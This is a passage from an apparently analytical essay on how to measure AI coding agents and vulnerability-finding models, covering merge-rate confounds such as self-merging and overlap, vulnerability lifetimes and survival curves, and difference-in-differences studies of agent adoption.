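The analyst first estimates this probability for every request, often with a logistic regression. The analyst can then match each request from Q with one from P that has a similar probability, and compare the merge rates of the matched groups. Alternatively, the analyst can weight each request from Q by 1/e and each from P by 1/(1 − e). After matching or weighting, the analyst checks that the two groups have similar characteristics.

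In the invented example, the score is 0.2 for documentation and 0.8 for features. Q's 200 documentation requests get a weight of 5 each and its 800 feature requests a weight of 1.25 each, so both tasks count as 1,000. Both tasks also count as 1,000 for P after weighting. The weighted merge rates are 75% for Q and 70% for P, so Q's 5-point advantage reappears.

The method works only where both agents had a real chance of doing the work, a requirement statisticians call overlap. If P never writes database code, there is no data on how well it would do there, and any regression estimate for that work is an extrapolation. Poor overlap can also make the weights unreliable, because a pull request with a score of 0.01 counts a hundred times if it came from Q.

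Yu and colleagues found little overlap when they applied propensity weights to the co-author question in the larger snapshot. Codex uses the line in 1.2% of its requests and Devin in 95.7%, so the line nearly gives away the agent. They discarded requests with scores close to 0 or 1 and tried several cut-offs:

| Scores kept | Requests kept, of 71,677 | Estimated difference in merge rate |
|---|---|---|
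| 0.01 to 0.99 | 36,599 | −1.3 points |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 18,893 | +1.1 points |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 11,678 | +1.7 points |

Every confidence interval included zero. Even the mildest cut-off removed half the data, leaving an unusual set of requests that could plausibly have gone either way.

Comparisons with human work have the same limit. *VeeReview* (2026) sampled 3,760 agent pull requests and looked for a human counterpart to each in the same repository within 90 days. It found no eligible candidate for 2,194 of them and ended up with 1,454 pairs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), which follows code after it is merged, had only 31 repositories with both Devin's code and the human code needed for comparison.

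Even with good overlap, a propensity score balances only the recorded variables. Users may give their hardest problems to the agent they trust most, and neither a pull request's title nor its size reliably shows how hard the problem was.

### Self-merging and screening before submission

Agents also differ in who opens the request and who decides on it. Copilot, Devin and Jules open requests through their own bot accounts. In the study by Qi and colleagues, someone other than the bot merged these requests in every case where the person merging was recorded. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work through the user's account, and users merged their own agent's work in 81%, 95% and 84% of merged cases, often within minutes. People also merge their own code, but less often. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters merged 77.5% of merged agent requests and 57.6% of merged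 human ones.

A user who plans to merge an agent's work can also inspect it first and discard the failures. Suppose two agents each make 100 attempts and get 50 right. One opens a pull request for every attempt, and the project merges the 50 good ones, for a merge rate of 50%. The other shows its work to the user, who discards 40 of the 50 failures and opens pull requests for the remaining 60 attempts. The project merges the 50 good ones, for a merge rate of 83%. The two agents are equally good, yet their merge rates are close to those of Copilot and Codex in the later snapshot.

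Adjusting for task or repository can't correct for this, because the discarded attempts never appear on GitHub. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a maintainer typically assigns Copilot an issue and the agent opens the pull request on its own, while developers call Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly from their own tools. The public record therefore probably contains a larger share of Copilot's failures than of Codex's.

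### Merged code that does not work

A merge shows that someone accepted the code. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes, chosen partly because they were practical to test. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered.

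In one case, Codex wrote a fix to make an audio library store calculated data so that zooming would not repeat the calculation. The code checked for stored data but never saved any, so the program still repeated the calculation each time. The library's owner merged the fix after four minutes.

Rejection is also a poor measure of failure. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 closed requests by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejected ones showed a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Devin also closes its own requests after a week without activity, so some of its rejections mean only that nobody looked at the request. Still, when Qi and colleagues reran 23 rejected fixes, only six fully reproduced the claimed improvement.

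### Detecting the agent and its model

All these comparisons also depend on recognising agents' work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags in authors' names and configuration files. When they checked 495 detections by hand, all those based on bot accounts were correct, compared with 75% to 92% for the other methods, depending on the method and the snapshot.

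Missed work is a bigger problem than false positives. The census found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025, but a search for its bot account alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3%. Even the larger number is a lower bound, since users can switch off all of these traces, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out.

Pull requests also capture a different share of each agent's work. AIDev has 814,522 pull requests from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code, while the census has 843 commits from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. Codex mostly submits its work through pull requests that lose its signature when merged, while Claude Code often commits directly. Counting only pull requests misses 79% of the repositories in which the commit search found Claude Code.

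The kind of work also differs between pull requests and commits. Khosravani and Mockus could compare the two for Devin because its work can be identified in both. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A merge rate therefore describes only the work that an agent submits through pull requests, which may be a small and unusual part of what it does.

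A researcher who has identified the agent still doesn't know which model it ran. Claude Code can run several models, and its name stays the same when Anthropic releases a new one. Hua sampled 1,219 merged pull requests whose commits named a Claude model and found that only 1.0% also named it in the description. When a description did name a model, it usually matched the model named in the commits, but a researcher who searches only descriptions will miss nearly all the relevant pull requests.

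### Rankings after adjustment

Codex's lead over Devin on bug fixes is the best-supported difference between two agents and the largest significant result in the task-by-task comparison. Codex also has the higher overall merge rate, 79.9% to 68.0%, when Pinna and colleagues restrict the data to the 11 weeks in which all five agents were active. For performance fixes, the merge rate is 73% for Codex and 30% for Devin, and Codex leads in every type of project with enough fixes from both to compare. Excluding the 37 performance fixes that Devin closed for inactivity would raise its rate only to about 41%.

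Self-merging could still account for much of that gap. Users merged about 240 of Codex's 296 accepted performance fixes themselves. Without those, Codex would have about 56 merges and 112 rejections, a merge rate of 33%, close to Devin's. That rate is too low, because users probably also closed some of the 112 themselves. So we can't tell how large Codex's advantage would be if independent maintainers judged all the work.

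Devin and Copilot are easier to compare in this respect because both work through bot accounts and other people merge their pull requests. Their order depends on the sample. Devin leads by 11 points in the full subset, trails by 6 among closed requests with outside feedback, and ties with Copilot at 68.0% in the 11 shared weeks. Copilot does better on bug fixes and performance fixes, so it may have an advantage there, but the overall ranking is unresolved. The rankings of Cursor and Claude Code are also uncertain because the order changes between snapshots and Claude Code has few requests in most categories.

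Hua's data allow a comparison between two models in the same harness, Claude Code. On seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, projects merged 91.7% of requests that named Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Claude Fable 5, which scores about 11 points higher on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The older model's apparent lead shrinks as the comparison becomes stricter:

| Comparison | Fable 5 minus Opus 4.8 (95% interval) |
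|---|---|
| All requests | −2.6 points (−4.6 to −0.5) |
| Same day | −2.3 points (−4.2 to −0.3) |
| Same developer | −2.1 points (−4.9 to +0.6) |
| Same developer and repository | −0.9 points (−3.5 to +1.7) |

The lead in the first row mostly reflects who used which model and where. The last row is compatible with a small advantage for either model, and it is weak evidence that they are equally capable because projects merged about nine requests in ten whichever model wrote them. In a related sample of Claude Code users, Hua found that users had merged 95% of their own requests. A better model can't raise the merge rate much when users already accept almost everything they submit, though it might let them attempt harder work or spend less time on corrections.

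## What the age of a vulnerability says about who could have found it

The 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox may be ones that earlier models missed or ones introduced in later code. Telling them apart requires knowing when each flaw entered the code, but most vulnerability records omit that date.

A vulnerability's lifetime is the time from its introduction into the code to its discovery or fix. Most studies use the fix, because it is easier to date. Lifetimes also make headlines, because finding a flaw that survived for 25 years seems to require exceptional ability.

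### Tracing a fix back to its cause

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measures a vulnerability's lifetime from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. The introducing commit is hard to identify. Researchers usually look for it by running `git blame`, which lists the commit that last changed each line of a file, and checking where the lines altered by the fix came from.

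This often gives the wrong date, because the last change to a line may only have reformatted it. Some fixes also add a missing check without altering any existing line, so researchers have to guess from the lines around it. An earlier method took the most recent candidate commit, which underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues instead average the candidates' dates, giving more weight to commits that account for more of the lines. On 1,171 flaws whose origins people had traced by hand, their method overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average. The true mean lifetime was 1,248 days.

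For individual flaws, though, the errors had a standard deviation of 932 days. These largely cancel out when averaged over many flaws, so the margin of error shrinks to about 395 days for the mean of 20 flaws and 176 days for the mean of 100. But the method can't show whether a particular flaw entered Firefox in March or June 2026.

A working test case is much better for that purpose. Someone can run it on the version that the earlier model searched, and if it triggers the flaw, the flaw was already there. Mozilla could run OpenAI's repeatable tests for the 81 flaws on the version that Mythos Preview searched. If a test doesn't trigger the flaw on the old version, the result is less conclusive, because the flaw may have been there but something else the test needs was missing.

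Some flaws also disappear and return. One memory error in the Linux kernel entered in 2015 and disappeared about a year later when a developer tidied the code. It came back six months after that, and developers fixed it within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues count the whole period in the error's age, although nobody could have found it while it was gone.

Old projects may have incomplete histories. Linux moved to git in April 2005 without importing its earlier history, so flaws introduced before then appear to date from then. The oldest bug that Qu (2026) lists in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* lasted 20.7 years, as long as the git history, so the bug may be older than that.

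### Survival curves and the hazard

A survival curve, S(t), gives the share of flaws that remain undiscovered t years after their introduction. The hazard is the chance per year that someone finds a flaw that has survived so far. If the hazard is constant at h, then

S(t) = e^(−ht)

The mean lifetime is then 1/h, and half the flaws are gone after 0.69/h years.

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 CVEs from 11 projects and could estimate lifetimes for 5,436. An exponential distribution fitted these lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days (4.1 years), which corresponds to about a 22% chance of discovery each year. If that chance is constant, a flaw that has survived for 20 years is as likely to be found in the next year as one that entered the code last month.

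Some flaws are still unfixed when a study ends. Statisticians call them right-censored, because their lifetimes are longer than the study could observe. The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes each flaw for as long as the study follows it:

S(t) = Π (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

The product runs over every time tₖ up to t when a flaw was fixed. Here nₖ is the number of flaws that were unfixed and under observation just before tₖ, and dₖ is the number fixed at tₖ.

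Suppose a study follows 100 flaws, and developers fix 20 in the first year. Another 30 entered the code only a year before the study ended, so they have no second-year data. Developers fix 10 of the remaining 50 in the second year. The estimated two-year survival is (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/50), or 64%. Leaving out the 30 censored flaws would give 57%, and assuming they all survived the second year would give 70%.

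*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator to study how long fixes take to reach older versions of Linux. The estimator suits that question because researchers can count known flaws awaiting a fix. For discovery, nₖ would have to include flaws that nobody knows about. Lifetime studies therefore describe the flaws people have found, which may differ from those still in the code.

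### Measured lifetimes

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) is an early study of this kind. It traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritised security. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in May 1998. Half of those 87 took more than 2.6 years to be reported, and the true median is probably higher because some flaws remained undiscovered.

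Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end, which implies a starting total of about 129. On that estimate, the chance that a remaining flaw would be found fell only a little, from 45% in the first half to 39% in the second, even though the number of reports halved.

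That estimate comes from a model fitted to the same reports, which don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. Reports could also have fallen because people lost interest. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* had earlier found that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox and concluded that both become less vulnerable with age.

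*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) found a median lifetime of 4.18 years across 201 vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries. Medians for individual libraries ranged from 1.65 years for GnuTLS to 12.43 for Mozilla's NSS. The study measured from the first affected release to the release with the patch. For OpenSSL, this gave a median of 4.1 years, while Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated 6.9 years from a sample of about the same size. The samples cover different years, and lifetimes measured from a release start later than those measured from a commit. A gap of two or three years between published lifetimes may therefore have little to do with the code. Curl's vulnerabilities have lasted about eight years on average, and the oldest lasted more than 25.

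| Study | Flaws covered | Sample | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | Those in OpenBSD at the start of the study | 87 | Median at least 2.6 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | CVEs in 11 projects | 5,436 dated | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Blessing and colleagues | CVEs in three cryptographic libraries | 201 | Mean 5.1 years, median 4.2 |
| Qu | Linux bugs with a traceable cause | 125,183 | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |
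| Przymus and colleagues | Linux CVEs, counted for each affected version | 32,857 records of 6,464 CVEs | Median 5.4 years |

The last two medians both describe Linux, and Alexopoulos and colleagues give a third Linux median of 3.7 years. Qu's sample includes any bug whose fix carries a tag naming the commit that caused it. Only 158 of the 125,183 bugs have a CVE identifier, so most are probably ordinary bugs that developers noticed quickly. Przymus and colleagues measure the time until the fix reaches each older version. They also count a CVE once for each version it affects, which gives more weight to old flaws because those affect more versions.

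### Recent code, missing flaws and the year of the fix

Flaws found in recent code can only have short lifetimes. Suppose the hazard of discovery never changes and flaws last four years on average. A 2026 study of flaws introduced in 2022 would include only the 63% found within four years, and their average lifetime would be 1.7 years. For flaws introduced in 2002, the average would be close to four years. A plot of average lifetime by year of introduction would therefore fall steeply in recent years, even though nobody had become better at finding flaws.

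Qu's data show such a fall, from an average of 9.9 years for kernel bugs introduced in 2010 to 0.8 years for those introduced in 2022. Qu warns that the recent bugs are right-censored, and prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. That share has a milder form of the same problem, because the total for 2022 leaves out bugs not yet found. Even with the same constant hazard as before, the share would be 23% for bugs introduced 12 years ago and 35% for those introduced four years ago.

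The 0% for 2010 is also hard to believe. Few fixes likely carried the tag in those years, so Qu could not trace a bug introduced and fixed in 2010. Only bugs that survived until the tag became common would appear, a bias called left truncation. Finding probably did get faster, since the share also rose from 54% for 2018 to 69% for 2022, but the full rise from 0% to 69% overstates the improvement.

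Grouping flaws by the year of their fix can create the opposite trend. A three-year-old package can't contain a ten-year-old flaw, so lifetimes tend to rise as packages age. In *Open Source, Open Threats?*, Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) studied 31,267 vulnerability reports on open-source packages and found that average lifetimes rose by 85% between 2017 and 2025. They treat this as a possible sign of declining security, but the aging of packages could also contribute to the rise. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that average lifetimes rose by 43 days a year in the 11 projects they studied. Lifetimes also moved closely with the age of the code in the projects where they compared the two.

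Qu first looked only at fixes from 2025, then at the full history:

| | Fixes from 2025 | Fixes from 2005 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 9,876 | 125,183 |
| Mean lifetime in years | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Median lifetime in years | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Lasted five years or more | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| Lasted ten years or more | 6.6% | 4.2% |

Qu considers the 2025 sample biased because it includes a backlog of very old bugs. The full history is also biased, because the records began in 2005. A bug fixed in 2010 could have a recorded lifetime of at most about five years, so the early fixes pull the average down.

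The sample from a single year is the better baseline for judging the bugs a model finds. Networking bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 5.2 years on average, against 2.9 years in the full history. A five-year-old networking bug that a model found in 2025 would look unusually old beside the full history, but it would be typical of the networking bugs people fixed that year.

### Does an old flaw need a better finder?

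The age of a vulnerability tells us how long people could have found it, but not how much effort they spent looking. A 25-year-old flaw may be in a file that nobody has opened in that time. The argument that whatever finds an old flaw must be more capable than the people who missed it therefore depends on the assumption that many people looked.

Qu examines a kernel bug that lasted 19 years. It leaked memory when a program listed network connections under particular conditions. The developer who fixed it could reproduce it by running one test script in a loop for about 20 minutes. Qu attributes the bug's long survival to nobody having run that sequence, so its age is little evidence of how difficult it was to understand.

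Earlier tools also found old flaws when they were used on code that people had neglected. In 2010 a kernel developer reported that most of the security holes then being disclosed were "ancient vulnerabilities" that new static analysis tools had found. These tools check source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Later, the kernel fuzzer syzkaller found flaws in USB drivers that were more than 13 years old.

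Vulnerabilities can often survive for years after someone first finds them. In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of an outsider finding a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and below 1% within 90 days, but notes that the collection was small and perhaps unusual.

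*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap in public records, though most flaws still had only one known finder. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, so these estimates are sensitive to the data and method.

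A low rediscovery rate may mean that a program has so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, so it doesn't prove that flaws are hard to find. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, compared with the roughly 8% expected if rediscoveries were spread evenly over a year. Searchers may have been using similar methods on the same code at the same time. Fixes would also concentrate rediscoveries near the start, because a flaw can't be rediscovered once it has been removed.

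Suppose 1,000 flaws entered a program in 2001, and the chance of finding each one in a given year stayed constant. With the mean lifetime of 4.1 years from Alexopoulos and colleagues, about 2 would remain in 2026. With a mean of eight years, like curl's, 44 would remain, and with RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, about 230. A few very old finds are therefore consistent with no change in the ability to find flaws, particularly when a search covers a lot of old code.

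These calculations assume that all flaws are equally likely to be found, which is unrealistic. Suppose half have a 30% chance of being found each year and half have a 3% chance. After ten years, 3% of the first group and 74% of the second remain undiscovered, so 96% of the remaining flaws come from the second group. Old flaws therefore tend to be ones that earlier searches were unlikely to find. But a flaw could have a low chance of being found because it is subtle or because it sits in a driver few people use, and we can't tell which from its age alone.

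A record of failed searches is better evidence than age that a flaw was hard to find. One of the curl flaws that AISLE found for the June release dates from 2001, so it was present during years of human review, the earlier AI scans and Mythos Preview's scan in May, none of which reported it. The flaw's age shows that all these searchers could have found it, but AISLE's find is impressive more because they missed it than because it was 25 years old.

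The strength of that evidence depends on how hard each searcher tried. If an older model searched the same file 50 times and missed the flaw every time, its chance of finding it in one run is probably below 6%. If it searched only once, it could have missed the flaw despite having an even chance of finding it. An analyst also has to look for flaws that the older model found and the newer one missed, because a list of only the newer model's finds will always favour the newer model.

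### Old flaws before and after a model's release

Flaws with known introduction dates allow a better before-and-after comparison than total counts. An analyst can take only flaws introduced before a fixed date, such as January 2020, and compare how quickly people found them before and after a model's release. New code can't add flaws to this group, so a rise in discoveries can't come from developers writing more flawed code.

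Suppose people found 300 of these flaws in the year before the release and 900 in the year after. If N flaws existed at the start, the yearly chance of discovery was 300/N in the first year and 900/(N − 300) in the second. The second divided by the first is

3N / (N − 300)

Nobody knows N, but it must be at least 1,200 because people found that many flaws. The ratio is 4 if N is 1,200 and approaches 3 as N grows, so the hazard rose by a factor of 3 to 4, however many flaws remain undiscovered.

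As with Mozilla's monthly fixes, the calculation doesn't show that the model caused the rise, because other things may have changed at the same time. An analyst would need to compare these projects with others that went through the same changes without the model.

Alexopoulos and colleagues ran a related test on an earlier technology, modern fuzzers, which came into wide use around 2016 and mainly find memory errors. They expected the average lifetime of memory flaws in Linux to rise while fuzzers cleared out old bugs, then fall as fuzzers caught new ones early. They found neither change. Memory flaws followed much the same trend as other kinds, even though the fuzzer syzkaller had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux.

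They suggest that most of those bugs never received CVEs, and that new fuzzing methods kept reaching old code that people thought they had already tested. Average lifetime is also an insensitive measure. A tool that triples the hazard for flaws of every age triples the number of finds, but at first their mix of ages stays the same. If the average started at four years, it would then fall towards 1.3 years as the old flaws ran out. An analyst who looked only at average age in the first months would conclude that the tool had done nothing. Counting finds from a fixed group of old flaws would show the change immediately.

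### Fresh code as a common starting point

Flaws introduced after the last AI scan are useful for a different reason: no earlier model has had a chance to remove them.

Suppose model P scans a project on June 1 and model Q scans it on September 1, after developers have fixed everything P found. The numbers are invented:

| Flaws found | P on June 1 | Q on September 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced more than three months before the scan | 34 | 18 |
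| Introduced in the last three months | 6 | 12 |
| All | 40 | 30 |

P found 40 flaws and Q found 30, but Q searched after P's finds had been removed. Q's 18 older flaws were all in the code on June 1, so P found 40 of at least 58 flaws, or at most 69%. In recently changed code, Q found 12 flaws and P found 6. If no other AI had searched the recent changes before either scan, earlier removals don't explain Q's lead there.

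With so few flaws, chance might explain the difference between the two rates. The 95% interval for the ratio of Q's rate to P's runs from about 0.75 to 5.3, so P could still be the better model. With 24 flaws against 12, the lower end would be almost exactly 1.

The comparison also assumes that developers introduced about as many flaws before each scan. Dividing by the number of changed lines helps, but a risky new feature or a switch to AI-written code could still give one period more flaws per line. Both models would also need to scan after a similar delay, because people remove many new flaws themselves. Qu's *Who Writes the Bugs?* reports that about 30% of traced kernel bugs are fixed by the developers who introduced them, after 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years for bugs that someone else fixes. Giving both models the same recent code would remove most of these problems.

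Finding enough fresh flaws may be difficult. Blessing and colleagues counted roughly one CVE for every thousand lines added to OpenSSL, so 24 flaws would require about 24,000 new lines. In OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter counted about 6.6 vulnerabilities per million lines, so 24 flaws would require about 3.6 million lines. Both counts include flaws that people took years to find, so a single scan would find fewer. An evaluator would probably have to combine recent changes from many projects.

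### The ages of each model's finds

We can also compare models by the age of the bugs they find, but people draw opposite conclusions from age. Headline writers treat finding old bugs as a sign of skill. For human developers, Qu instead associates skill with finding bugs early, identifying 117 "super-reviewers" who fixed bugs that had lasted 1.1 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for the kernel as a whole.

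Part of that gap exists because Qu's definition included only people whose average was at least 20% below the kernel's. The code they worked on also matters, since two of the fastest concentrated on Intel's graphics driver, where fuzzing is extensive and most people find bugs quickly. A developer who moved from that driver to the rarely tested code for vehicle networks would probably start fixing much older bugs, even if their skill stayed the same.

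The same applies to models, so an analyst should compare the age of their finds with the age of the code they searched. Suppose P searches mostly old code and Q mostly new code, and neither project has had an AI scan before:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of old code searched | 900,000 | 200,000 |
| Old flaws found | 18 | 6 |
| Lines of new code searched | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| New flaws found | 4 | 32 |

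Old flaws make up 82% of P's finds and only 16% of Q's, but these shares don't show that P is better at finding long-hidden bugs, because they depend on how much old code each searched. Per 100,000 lines of old code, P found 2 old flaws and Q found 3. On new code, both found 4 flaws per 100,000 lines. Q's lead on old code rests on six flaws, which are too few to be confident of it. Comparing the rates also assumes that the lines each searched were equally likely to contain flaws, which is doubtful because the two projects have different developers and testing histories.

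## Difference-in-differences when projects adopt or lose a model at different times

Two projects with different developers and testing histories make a poor direct comparison, but an analyst can compare how much each one changes. Difference-in-differences takes the change in projects that gain access to a model (the exposed group) and subtracts the change over the same months in projects that don't (the unexposed group). The result estimates the model's effect if, without the model, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

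### Levels and ratios

Suppose monthly security fixes rise from 5 to 20 in projects that get a model and from 5 to 12 in projects that don't (the numbers are invented). Then

effect = (20 − 5) − (12 − 5) = 15 − 7 = 8

Fixes rose by 15 a month in projects with the model and by 7 in projects without it. The rise of 7 may have come from outsiders sending more reports to everyone. Subtracting it leaves 8 extra fixes a month for the model, whereas comparing only before and after would attribute all 15 to it. The effect can also be calculated as a ratio. Fixes rose 4-fold with the model and 2.4-fold without it, and 4/2.4 is 1.67, so the model raised fixes by two thirds. Both calculations imply that the exposed projects would have had 12 fixes a month without the model.

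They agree only because both groups started at 5. Baselines rarely match in practice, since large projects often get access first. Suppose the counts look like this instead:

| | Before | After | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed projects | 10 | 20 | +10 | 2 |
| Unexposed projects | 2 | 8 | +6 | 4 |
| Estimated effect | | | +4 | 0.5 |

The model added 4 fixes a month if we calculate its effect in levels, but halved them if we use ratios. The levels calculation assumes that the exposed projects would have gained 6 fixes without the model and reached 16, while the ratio calculation assumes that they would have quadrupled to 40. We can't tell from the counts which assumption is right, because nobody observed those projects without the model.

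Knowledge of the projects may help in choosing between levels and ratios. If each project gained one new volunteer who fixes about six bugs a month, levels make more sense. If outsiders began searching every line of public code with AI tools, larger projects should have received more reports, and ratios make more sense. It is safest to use unexposed projects with baselines close to those of the exposed ones, because the two calculations then nearly agree.

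### Parallel trends and event studies

The assumption behind the method is called parallel trends. If Y(0) is a project's count without the model, the assumption is that

average change in Y(0), exposed projects = average change in Y(0), unexposed projects

The exposed projects can be larger, older or buggier than the others, because constant differences cancel in the subtraction. The parallel-trends assumption fails if the groups were already changing at different rates, or if some projects got the model because of a recent change. For example, a project that asks for a scan after an unusually bad month would probably have had a better next month without the scan.

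Nobody can test the assumption directly, since the exposed projects have no later months without the model. Analysts look at earlier months instead. An event study estimates a separate gap between the groups for each month before and after adoption:

Yᵢₜ = μᵢ + λₜ + Σₕ τₕ × 1[t = Eᵢ + h] + eᵢₜ

Here μᵢ is the baseline of project i, λₜ is whatever affects every project in month t, and Eᵢ is the month when project i adopts the model. The bracket equals 1 when month t falls h months after adoption and 0 otherwise, so τₕ is the gap h months after adoption, or before it if h is negative. The gaps before adoption should be close to zero, and the gaps after it show whether the effect grows or fades.

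Passing this check is only mildly reassuring. A small study may fail to detect a real difference in trends, and no study can detect a change that begins in the adoption month. If a company hires ten security engineers in the week it gets a new model, its earlier months will look fine, but the estimate will still be wrong.

### Why the ordinary regression fails when adoption is staggered

Projects usually adopt at different times. The traditional approach puts them all into one regression with a single effect, β:

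Yᵢₜ = μᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is 1 from the month project i adopts the model. Economists call this two-way fixed effects, because every project and every month gets its own baseline. With two groups and one adoption date, β equals the simple difference-in-differences. With several dates it can be badly wrong, as three invented projects show:

| Project | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
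| A, adopts in month 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| B, adopts in month 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C, never adopts | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without the model, all three projects would have stayed at 5 fixes. The model added 5 and then 20 fixes in A, and 5 in B, for an average of 10. The regression gives a β of 5. If C is left out, β is −2.5, which wrongly implies that the model reduced fixes when it increased them every time it was used.

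The error arises because the regression also uses A as a control for B. Between months 2 and 3, B's count rose by 5 and A's by 15, because the effect in A was still growing. The regression treats A's rise as something that would have happened anyway, so the effect in B looks like −10. Averaging this with the correct +5 from month 2 gives −2.5. Including C helps, but the regression then gives no weight to A's third month, when the effect was largest. The effects of AI models are likely to grow as operators learn to use them and improve their harnesses.

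The imputation estimator, which Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess published in 2024, avoids this. It first estimates the project and month baselines from untreated data only, which here are all of C's months and the months before adoption for A and B. It then predicts the count each project would have had without adopting in each month after adoption, subtracts the prediction from the actual count and averages the differences. In the example, every prediction is 5, so the differences are 5, 20 and 5, and the average is the correct 10. Each month the method covers must have at least one project that hasn't yet adopted, and the method still depends on parallel trends.

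### Four studies of coding-agent adoption

Khosravani and Mockus counted commits in four established projects that adopted OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The total rose 4.98 times, from 151 in the six months before adoption to 752 in the five months after, so the monthly rate rose sixfold. They present the increase as a description and warn against treating it as an effect. In their monthly counts, two of the four projects had no commits until the month before adoption, so they were probably just getting started. More than half of the later commits came in the first month after adoption, and in the fifth month the four projects together made only seven. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this pattern would have occurred in young projects anyway.

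Four studies add such a group. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied repositories that adopted Cursor, and dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) dated adoption by a repository's first pull request from an autonomous agent, and separated repositories with signs of an earlier AI editor from those without. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examined Java projects for architectural smells, which are troublesome patterns in how parts of a program depend on each other. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied individual developers at a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year.

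| Adopters | Number of adopters and controls | Output | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories adopting Cursor | 806 and 1,380 | Commits +2.6%*, lines added +28.6% | Warnings +30.3%, complexity +41.6% |
| Repositories adopting an agent first | 401 and 606 | Commits +36.3%, lines added +76.6% | Warnings +17.7%, complexity +34.9% |
| Repositories adopting an agent after an AI editor | 117 and 73 | Commits +3.1%*, lines added −6.3%* | Warnings +19.0%*, complexity +42.9% |
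| Java projects adopting an agent | 74 and 77 | Total code +12.8% | Number of smells +1.1%* |
| Developers at one company | 451 and 113 | Pull requests +46% | No rise in reverted changes |

*Not statistically significant. "Warnings" are from tools that check code without running it.

These effects are far smaller than a factor of five. Differences between the tools and projects explain some of the gap, but the event study for Cursor suggests how a short before-and-after window can mislead. Commits rose by 55% in the first month, and lines added were three to five times as high, but both gains had disappeared after two months. He et al. suspect that many developers tried the tool and then stopped using it. More complex code may also have slowed developers down, though by their estimate complexity would have to triple to cancel the whole gain.

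Agarwal and colleagues found lasting gains only where an agent was a project's first visible AI tool, and they interpret this as diminishing returns. Chance alone would not easily produce such a large difference between these projects and those that already used AI editors. But the projects that already used AI editors were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68, and popular projects may review agents' work more slowly. Their 95% interval for lines added runs from about −35% to +36%, so a considerable gain remains possible. The study also required adopters, but not controls, to have at least ten agent pull requests. This favours adopters that stayed busy after adopting, so the estimated gains are probably too high.

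The checks on earlier months gave mixed results. Every outcome in the Cursor study passed, and so did smell density in the Java projects. Agarwal and colleagues found some significant gaps in warnings and complexity before adoption, which they call concerning. Among projects with an earlier AI editor, complexity was already significantly higher two months before the first agent pull request, so adopting the agent can't explain all of the 42.9%.

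The choice of unit can change a study's conclusion. In the Java study, smells per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7% after adoption because adopters added more code, while the number of smells hardly changed. The drop is therefore not evidence that the architecture improved. Larsen and Moghaddam warn that any per-line measure has this problem when the tool affects the number of lines. For example, vulnerabilities per thousand lines would fall if a coding agent doubled the size of a program and introduced only a few new flaws.

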